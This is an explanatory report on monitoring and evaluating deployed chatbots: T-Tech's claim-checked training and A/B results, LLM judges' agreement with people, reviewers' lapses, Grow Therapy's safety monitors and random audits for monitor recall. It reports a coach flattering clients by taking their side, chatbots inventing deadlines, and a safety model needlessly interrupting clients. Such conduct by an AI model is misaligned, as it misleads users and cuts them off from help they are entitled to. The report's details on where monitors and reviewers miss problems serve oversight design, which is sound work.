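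One of these experiments isolates the effect of checking staff claims before using them as training targets. The researchers gave support and coverage equal weight in both versions, but measured coverage against all staff claims in one and only verified claims in the other. According to an LLM judge, using only verified claims lowered the share of answers flagged as unsupported from 39.1% to 32.5%, but also lowered the share of cases in which the chatbot addressed the customer's need from 72.6% to 68.3%. The chatbot gave answers equally often in both versions.

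### Offline results

The offline test replayed 500 conversations that the old chatbot had passed to staff. Each version wrote one response. "Hallucination" here means a claim the evidence doesn't support, a distortion of the evidence or a breach of the rules for replies.

| Version | Answers flagged for hallucination | Customer's need addressed | Cases given an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
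| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with self-critique | 15.8% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| Imitation-trained | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The final version had the lowest hallucination rate, while self-critique helped GPT-5.5 only slightly. These rates are calculated only over answers, and the final version answered far more often than the imitation-trained one, which more often asked a question or sent the customer elsewhere. Per 100 conversations, the two versions gave nearly the same number of flagged answers, about 7.6 for the final version and 8.2 for the imitation-trained one, but the final version gave 81 unflagged answers compared with 52.

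A second sample of 500 later conversations gave similar results, with 7.1% of the final version's answers flagged and 11.2% of the imitation-trained version's. The second sample was a useful check because the researchers had used the first to choose between versions, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is.

Most of the improvement came from fewer invented facts and broken rules. The judge found information from outside the evidence in 6.0% of the imitation-trained version's answers and 0.8% of the final version's. Distortions of the evidence fell only from 10.2% to 8.0%. In a typical distortion, the chatbot would take a passage about a status changing within 96 hours and tell the customer that her bonus will arrive within 96 hours. Better search wouldn't have fixed this, because when the researchers gave the final version the correct passages in 207 conversations, its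 hallucination rate fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%.

It is harder to dismiss the drop in the share of customers whose need the chatbot addressed. According to the judge, the final version failed to address the need in more than a quarter of cases, twice as often as GPT-5.5. But that judge also made mistakes. On held-out replies, it caught 75% of the errors of this kind that a majority of human reviewers had marked, and 65% of its flags were correct.

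### How far the hallucination judge agreed with people

T-Tech tested the hallucination judge, GPT-5.5, on 1,025 replies that its support-quality staff had reviewed, counting a reply as bad if at least one reviewer had flagged an error. The judge's precision was 83% and its recall 74%, but kappa was only 0.38. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Reviewers flagged an error | Reviewers flagged nothing | Total |
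|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 523 | 107 | 630 |
| Judge didn't flag | 184 | 211 | 395 |
| Total | 707 | 318 | 1,025 |

Precision looks high partly because reviewers found fault with 69% of these replies. The judge flagged 107 of the 318 replies that reviewers passed, a false-positive rate of 34%. That rate can't apply to the final version's answers, because the judge flagged only 8.6% of them, and using 34% in the correction formula would give a negative error rate. The 8.6% is useful for comparing versions but isn't an estimate of how many answers were wrong.

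Stoianov and colleagues then examined all 291 disagreements. In 70 cases, the annotation software had garbled currency symbols and reviewers had blamed the reply. In another 40, the judge had noticed missing information that the reviewers overlooked. Correcting these 110 labels raises kappa to 0.62. That figure is probably too high, because every corrected label came from a disagreement, so correcting it could only increase agreement. The researchers also confirmed 103 serious errors that the judge had missed.

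Replacing the judge changed the rates but not the ranking. Three other models, two of them from outside the GPT family, also flagged the final version less often than the imitation-trained one. The final version's rate ranged from 1.5% with Kimi K3 as the judge to 9.5% with GPT-5.2.

### Live results

In the main A/B test, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the old or new chatbot for eight days. Each handled more than 17,500 conversations.

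| Measure | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Mean satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The new chatbot also cut staff time per customer by 30.4%. Satisfaction was slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance, and only about one conversation in ten had a rating.

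A conversation can be closed with the problem unsolved, so repeat contact is a useful second measure, but the result depends on how long one waits before counting. The gap between the chatbots' repeat-contact rates was 5.2 percentage points after two days and 2.9 after five. It may have narrowed because some customers came back later.

In an example about support chatbots in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a case as resolved only if the customer neither goes to staff nor comes back within seven days. T-Tech doesn't publish a combined rate for the two outcomes. If its separate rates cover the same conversations, between 41% and 60% of those with the new chatbot were closed and stayed closed for five days, compared with 21% to 57% for the old one. Because these ranges overlap, the published figures don't show how much of the rise in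 closures came from solving more problems.

The fall in errors is good evidence that the new chatbot served customers better, but little evidence about whether it made fewer false statements. The reviewers didn't know which version they were assessing, and an error counted only if at least three of the five marked it. The percentages are consistent with errors in 88 of 340 interactions for the old chatbot and 38 of 407 for the new one. Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to what the customer needed, from 17.1% to 1.5%. Unrelated advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, possibly by chance. None of the five published error categories covers false facts. The old chatbot sent prewritten texts, so it may have invented very little.

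In a separate review of 722 segments of the new chatbot's conversations, assessors found critical errors in 0.7%, well below T-Tech's limit of 5%. They didn't review the old chatbot's conversations in this way.

After launch, reviewers recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations (12.07%), compared with 38 of 407 interactions (9.3%) in the A/B test. The increase doesn't show that the chatbot got worse. Chance alone could explain it, since the A/B result is compatible with a true rate of up to 12.6%. Customers may also have asked different questions, T-Tech may have chosen the conversations for review differently, and no control group was running after launch. The 12.07% can't be compared with the 0.7% either, because the 0.7% counts only critical errors.

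### What the trial shows about claim checking

The A/B test can't isolate the effect of claim checking, because the whole chatbot changed. One of the other changes was a new tool for finding missing applications. The chatbot used it in only 2.0% of conversations, so the tool explains at most 2 of the 17.5 percentage points by which closures rose.

In an earlier trial, T-Tech randomly assigned 19,118 customers over nine days to the old chatbot or one of four candidates. One candidate, the template-trained version described earlier, appears in the table as "style-trained". Assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each of the three candidates T-Tech had trained.

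| Version | Answers flagged offline | Closed without staff | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | not tested | 63.3% | not reviewed |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8–17.5% | 85.2% | not reviewed |
| Imitation-trained | 13.6% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Style-trained | 23.5% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The range for GPT-5.5 covers its offline results with and without self-critique. Although T-Tech had not trained GPT-5.5 on the claim-based reward, the model closed about as many conversations as the final version, and any difference could be due to chance. A capable model with good tools was apparently enough to produce the rise in closures. Walker may still have contributed through the repairs to the knowledge base, but every version ran with those repairs, so the trial did not measure their effect.

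The difference in critical errors is better evidence for the claim-based reward. The 95% confidence intervals for the final and imitation-trained versions, 0.4–1.8% and 2.1–4.6%, don't overlap. Assessors also found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final version's answers and 5.0% of the imitation-trained version's, close to the judge's offline figures for invented facts. This agreement makes it likely that the final version invented fewer facts.

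But scoring each reply's claims against the evidence during training evidently wasn't enough. The style-trained version's reward did this too, and its rate of critical errors was still about as high as the imitation-trained version's. The final version gave more weight to whether the evidence supported the claims, and it used the list of ten faults, which the researchers had drawn from human reviewers' comments on 674 answers. In the offline test, replacing a general score for following the rules with this list and a penalty for missing the customer's need lowered the hallucination rate from 12.3% to 8.1%. It also raised the share of cases in which the chatbot addressed that need from 60.5% to 70.5%.

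An LLM judge had removed flagged answers from the imitation-trained version's training examples, so the trial compares two ways of using automated checks in training and has no version trained without them. A live trial of the final reward with verified and unverified staff claims would test Walker's contribution directly.

### Closures and offline scores as guides to quality

GPT-5.5's result shows why an operator shouldn't use closures to measure correctness. The judge flagged its answers about twice as often as the final version's, but customers were just as likely to leave without asking for staff. Customers usually can't tell when a deadline is invented. Without an expert review of GPT-5.5's live conversations, nobody knows how many false answers the closed conversations contained.

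Politeness is no better as a guide. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who wrote politely about a failed refund, thanked the support agent and then rated the conversation 1 out of 5.

The offline scores didn't predict closures either. Neither the hallucination rate nor the share of needs addressed ranked the four candidates in order of live closure rate. The style-trained version beat the final version on similarity to the staff templates but closed fewer conversations, and it cut staff time by only 11.0%, compared with 28.6% for the final version. The similarity judge's ratings agreed reasonably well with people's (kappa = 0.63), so a poor judge probably doesn't explain the result.

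The bank Nubank reports the opposite. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared versions of a chatbot that helps customers whose bank cards haven't arrived. Versions that failed less often in offline tests had higher customer satisfaction and closed more cases without staff. The researchers work for Nubank. Later versions also gained new abilities, such as ordering a replacement card, which could have improved both the offline and live results. The correlation is therefore less informative about small changes in wording or training.

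Nubank's offline tests may also have measured something closer to the outcome it wanted. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) had a judge check whether a later chatbot passed customers to staff unnecessarily. In a live A/B test, a model chosen through simulated conversations then raised the share of cases that customers completed without staff by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. Unnecessary transfers clearly affect how many customers reach staff, whereas customers often can't see the hallucinations that T-Tech's score measures.

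Customers can also change what they ask once a chatbot changes, so *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) warns that comparing models on the same fixed messages isn't enough to predict a live A/B test. T-Tech's offline test had this limitation because each conversation stopped after one response.

Schultzberg argues that an operator needs many comparable past changes, each with both an offline and a live result, to learn whether its offline score predicts live results. T-Tech's four candidates are too few. Even an operator with a long record can lose the ability to tell whether the score still predicts live results if it starts releasing changes on offline scores alone, because it no longer measures their live effects. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of those changes to an A/B test anyway.

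## Dividing the reading between monitors and people

T-Tech used LLM judges to train and compare its chatbots, but the best evidence that the final version made fewer serious mistakes came from people, who read 800 conversations from each version the company had trained. Reading conversations is slow, so an operator has to decide which ones its staff should read and which to leave to monitors.

### Having a person check every reply

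The most cautious policy is to have a person approve every reply before the user sees it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a medical review, recommends this for trials in which a language model drafts messages to patients. In one study it cites, health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of evaluations. But the questions came from a public forum, and the study did not measure the answers' effect on patients' health.

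People can remove many errors by checking. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common in these notes that the people checking them probably expected to find some. *For the record* also warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

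The main drawback is the time required. Clinicians in a simulation covered by the same review took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a New York health system where a language model drafted a reply to every patient message. The 75 staff members in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts, and 80% of the messages never received a response, which meant that many drafts only gave staff more to read.

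*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians can't review every output of a widely used chatbot. It describes an AI coach from Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians. Patients use the coach between therapy sessions, and they had 352,649 conversations with it in about ten months.

The number of conversations alone doesn't prove their point. At five minutes each, reading all of them would take about 29,400 hours. But more than half of the company's clinicians have a client who uses the coach. If those clinicians shared the reading equally, each would read about 28 conversations in ten months, which would take about 14 minutes a month. Someone would have to pay for that time, but it isn't an impossible amount.

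Approving each reply in advance is much harder to defend. A client who writes at two in the morning would have to wait until a clinician was awake, which defeats the purpose of a coach available between sessions. Scult and colleagues also doubt that people would catch the mistakes, citing research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events after 30 minutes.

### Missing what rarely appears

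People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People could distinguish targets from other objects about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but the true figure may be lower because small studies tended to report larger shifts. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

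The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers of chatbot conversations rarely get such feedback, and they classify text instead of searching pictures. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen the category as examples become rarer. A reviewer who sees fewer false refund promises might therefore start marking slightly vague wording as bad, which would hide the chatbot's improvement. An operator can detect either change by adding old conversations whose labels are already settled to the reviewers' work.

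Attempts to help people find rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one research team tried seven remedies and only one helped people find more of them. The team inserted short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases worked no better than having two people read each scan.

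A monitor can help with this problem by giving reviewers a queue where bad conversations are common. If 30% of the flagged conversations are bad, reviewers have reason to stay alert. The problem returns when they read unflagged conversations, where bad ones are much rarer.

Reviewers may also become less careful as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through a total of 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

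The agents may have written better code, which the researchers couldn't measure directly. But the proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but no decline in the language of their comments. So well-written comments don't prove that a reviewer is still paying attention. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

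### Deferring to the machine's verdict

A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict may accept it even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
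|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when given a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran a closer test of people who oversee an LLM judge. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the judge could be wrong but did not disclose that they had planted 26 errors of at least two points on a five-point scale.

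The experts disagreed with the planted scores (gave an agreement rating of 1 or 2) only 44% of the time. They also disagreed with 10% of the judge's correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible, and 29% of two-point errors. Dong and colleagues fairly conclude that experts can recognise many of the judge's mistakes, but the experts missed more than half of them.

Few experts adopted the planted errors as their own, however. They changed 21% of their 312 scores on the affected items, and 17% of those changes, or about 11 scores, moved towards the planted score. Having already committed to a score may have protected them, but the study can't confirm this because no group saw the judge's scores first.

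Looking up evidence doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, people judged long answers from GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right. After researching the answers online, they became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

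People who oversee AI agents show similar overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign. They often missed these mistakes while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

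A shop can apply these findings by asking reviewers "Does the payment system show this refund?" instead of "Does this reply look right?", which invites a generic check. The review software should hide the monitor's score until the reviewer has judged the reply.

### Grow Therapy's coaching tool

Grow Therapy uses two automated monitors and human clinicians to read its AI coach's conversations with clients. The coach is a language model with instructions written by clinical psychologists. It helps clients reflect and practise skills between sessions, but its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis.

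Before releasing a new version of the instructions, the company tests it in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more of his medicine than prescribed. An LLM judge scores the conversations, and the company compares samples of these scores with clinicians' ratings. Versions that pass go on to an A/B test against the current one.

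During live conversations, a separate language model reads each client message while the coach prepares its reply. It looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. For a milder concern, the coach asks whether the client is safe and offers resources. For a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

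Afterwards, another language model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection. They give priority to conversations with safety events and read a larger share of those that scored poorly or were unusually long. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Clinicians' reading led to two fixes. They noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, which interrupted their conversations, so the company changed the model's thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced these interruptions without making the system worse at detecting real danger, but they give no figures for either.

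The reviewers also noticed that the coach took clients' side in personal conflicts. If a client kept complaining about a friend, the coach increasingly adopted the client's view instead of helping her consider her own part in the quarrel. The company traced this partly to the coach's memory, which kept so much of the client's account that the coach began to mirror it. Engineers shortened the memory, and the score for avoiding flattery improved. The paper doesn't report how much it improved or whether people or a model measured it. A coach that remembers less could also forget something important a client said earlier, so the fix needs a test for that too.

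Both repairs required someone to notice a pattern across conversations and judge it to be a fault, which is a good reason to keep people reading the conversations. The repairs don't show that the whole system makes clients safer, because no comparison group used the coach without the system. The paper reports that clients' language became more positive in 61.9% of conversations, but a coach that flattered its clients could produce the same result.

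### A fourfold difference and the recall behind it

The paper's main result is that clinicians confirmed flagged conversations as lower in quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues say that the flags therefore capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns". Whether they do depends on the share of conversations that the judge flags, which the paper doesn't report. If the judge flags a share *f*, then

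recall = 4*f* / (4*f* + 1 − *f*)

| Share of conversations flagged | Recall |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% |

If the judge flags 10% of conversations, it catches less than a third of the poor ones. Flagging 10% at random would catch only 10% of them, so the judge would still be useful for directing clinicians' attention. But a good monitor can separate good conversations from bad ones much more sharply. If 5% of conversations are bad, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, a flagged conversation is about 40 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one.

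Part of the gap may come from the clinicians, since experts often disagree about quality, which would make any monitor look worse. The fourfold figure could also be too high if the clinicians saw the judge's score and some deferred to it. The paper doesn't report whether they could see it.

The judge and the safety model seem to partly duplicate each other. When the judge flagged a conversation in which the safety model had also intervened, clinicians were less likely to rate it as a problem. The intervention had often already improved the conversation.

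The paper also doesn't report recall for the safety model, where a miss could do the most harm. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They had data that outsiders lack, but nobody independent has checked their account.

### A random audit worked through

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month and the monitor flags 4,000. For an audit, reviewers read a random sample of 400 flagged conversations and another of 200 unflagged ones.

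| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |
| Read by people | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Bad among those read | 120 (30%) | 6 (3%) | 126 |
| Estimated bad in the whole log | 1,200 | 2,880 | 4,080 |

The monitor flags 1,200 of the 4,080 bad conversations, a recall of about 29%. Flagged conversations are ten times as likely to be bad as unflagged ones, but there are 24 times as many unflagged conversations, so most of the bad ones are unflagged.

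The reviewers read one in ten of the flagged conversations but only one in 480 of the others, so each bad conversation in the unflagged sample stands for 480 in the log. Of the 126 bad conversations they found, 120 had a flag, but the resulting figure of 95% overstates recall because it ignores this difference in sampling.

With only six such conversations, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged conversations that are bad runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, and the interval for recall runs from about 16% to 48%. If the operator repeats the audit for four months and finds the same proportions, combining the results narrows the interval for recall to about 22–38%. The results can only be combined this way if the chatbot and the monitor stay the same over those months.

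The bad conversations that reviewers miss would make the monitor look better than it is. If reviewers missed 7% of the bad conversations in the flagged sample and 30% in the unflagged one, as in the picture search, correcting for this would lower the estimated recall from 29% to 24%. Mixing the two samples and hiding the flags should help, since bad conversations would then make up about a fifth of what each reviewer reads.

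*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared an automated release gate's decisions with blind human assessments. Two people independently assessed 60 test cases, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. One person's agreement with the gate was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.17), and the other's was no better than chance (kappa = 0.00). The two people didn't agree closely with each other either (kappa = 0.36), so unclear criteria may explain part of their disagreement with the gate.

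### Splitting a fixed number of hours

Suppose the reviewers in the audit have 50 hours a month, enough to read 600 conversations at five minutes each. The table shows what different splits would produce on average.

| Flagged read | Unflagged read | Bad conversations found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 180 | none |
| 400 | 200 | 126 | 16–48% |
| 300 | 300 | 99 | 18–45% |
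| 100 | 500 | 45 | 19–43% |

Reading only flagged conversations finds the most bad ones but gives no information about recall. The first 200 unflagged conversations give an operator most of what can be learned about recall in a single month. Reading 500 instead of 200 narrows the interval only slightly, and the operator finds 81 fewer bad conversations to correct. A sensible plan is to reserve about a third of the hours for the random sample and let the results accumulate. A larger share makes sense just after a change to the chatbot, when old results no longer apply.

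Managers have to set aside time for urgent flags before dividing the rest of the reading. A conversation that suggests a user is in danger can't wait for the monthly sample, so someone has to be available to read it at night and at weekends. When such flags increase, managers will be tempted to take the time from the random sample, because skipping it has no visible consequences. But without that sample, nobody will notice when the monitor begins to miss more problems.

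Reviewers should spend their remaining hours on the flags where reading can prevent the most harm. A shop might read every flag about a false refund promise soon enough to correct it with the customer, but only a sample of the flags about tone. Once reviewers have traced errors in 20 conversations to the same faulty help page, they learn little from the 21st, although each affected customer may still need a correction.

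A better monitor or chatbot can also reduce how much people have to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. An operator choosing between chatbots should therefore compare how much reading each one requires as well as their accuracy.

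### Re-testing the monitor when something changes

An operator should re-test a monitor after a new version of the chatbot, a new product, an advertising campaign or a change in the shop's rules. A new product may bring unfamiliar questions, and a campaign may bring customers who write in another language. The operator should also re-test at regular intervals, in case it missed a change.

Running the monitor every week on the same stored conversations shows whether the monitor has changed, but not whether customers' questions have. To detect a change in the questions, people have to label new conversations, including those the monitor didn't flag.

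The random audit can serve as an alarm. If reviewers read 200 unflagged conversations a week and usually find about six bad ones, they will find 12 or more by chance in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. The operator could run a full re-test whenever reviewers find 12 or more. If the true rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the alarm would go off in a given week just over half the time, and within three weeks about 90% of the time. For dangerous faults, a single missed case should be enough to start an investigation.

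A change in the rules can make old labels wrong. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, a stored reply that correctly gave the limit as 30 days would be false today. The reference sample should therefore record which policy applied to each conversation. The shop also needs to write some examples that test the changed rule, because enough real ones may take weeks to appear.

Scult and colleagues recommend looking for growing agreement between the monitor and clinicians as a sign that oversight is improving. This agreement is encouraging only if the clinicians give their verdicts without seeing the monitor's. Otherwise, they may have learned to agree with the monitor.

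### Decisions that need a person

Whoever set the criteria for a bad reply and the threshold for flagging should also approve any later changes to them. Otherwise, an engineer could reduce false alarms by quietly redefining what counts as a bad reply.

A person should also decide any case in which a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, such as closing an account, reporting a user to the police or refusing a large refund. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise AI agents while the agents work, because some of their actions are costly or irreversible. If a shop's chatbot can cancel orders or transfer money, it is better for a person to approve its large transactions than every sentence it writes.

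Waiting for a person can also be dangerous, so it is reasonable for Grow Therapy's software to act before the therapist does. Showing a crisis line unnecessarily does limited harm, but deciding when a client can safely return to the coach requires knowing the client. The arrangement still depends on the therapist receiving and reading the notification, and ChatGPT's parental alerts often failed to arrive in testing.

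People add the most when they have information the software lacks. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But when people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. A reviewer who can phone the warehouse, for example, can correct a monitor that has only the chat log. A reviewer who sees the same text as the monitor, has 30 seconds and can't change the outcome will add little.

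*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act will require that overseers of high-risk AI systems can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The paper's checklist for recruitment systems also covers whether overseers can override the output and whether more than one person reviews each case. A chatbot that screens job applicants could fall under the Act's high-risk rules, but one that answers questions about parcels normally wouldn't.

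### What users should know about who reads their conversations

With random audits, staff may read a conversation even if nothing in it is suspicious. Grow Therapy limits this reading to designated quality reviewers and the client's own therapist. Therapists can open their clients' coaching conversations at any time, whether or not a monitor has flagged them. That may help with treatment, but a client who uses the coach to complain about her therapist may not expect the therapist to read the complaint. The paper doesn't describe what the company tells clients about this access.

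Before the first message, an operator should tell users in plain language:

- that software reads every conversation
- that people may read some of them, including ones chosen at random
- whether those people are the operator's staff, an outside company or someone the user knows
- what could lead the operator to contact a parent, a therapist or the police
- how long it keeps the conversations, and whether it uses them to train a model

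Reviewers doing a random audit rarely need to know who wrote a conversation, so the software can remove names, addresses and order numbers first. It can't remove every identifying detail, and someone who knows the user may recognize her from a description of a divorce or an illness. Staff who handle urgent flags do need a name and contact details, but only those staff should have access to them. The operator should record each time someone opens a conversation.

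Some users will write less openly once they know that others may read their messages. In mental health, this could keep a client from mentioning what the monitor is meant to detect. Not telling users would avoid this only until they found out, and it would deny them an informed choice about what to share.

Users also need to know when nobody is reading their messages. A teenager who has heard that "a safety team monitors conversations" may believe that an adult has seen her message and will respond. If a person reads only flagged conversations, and not until the next morning, the chatbot should tell her so and give her a number where someone will answer now.
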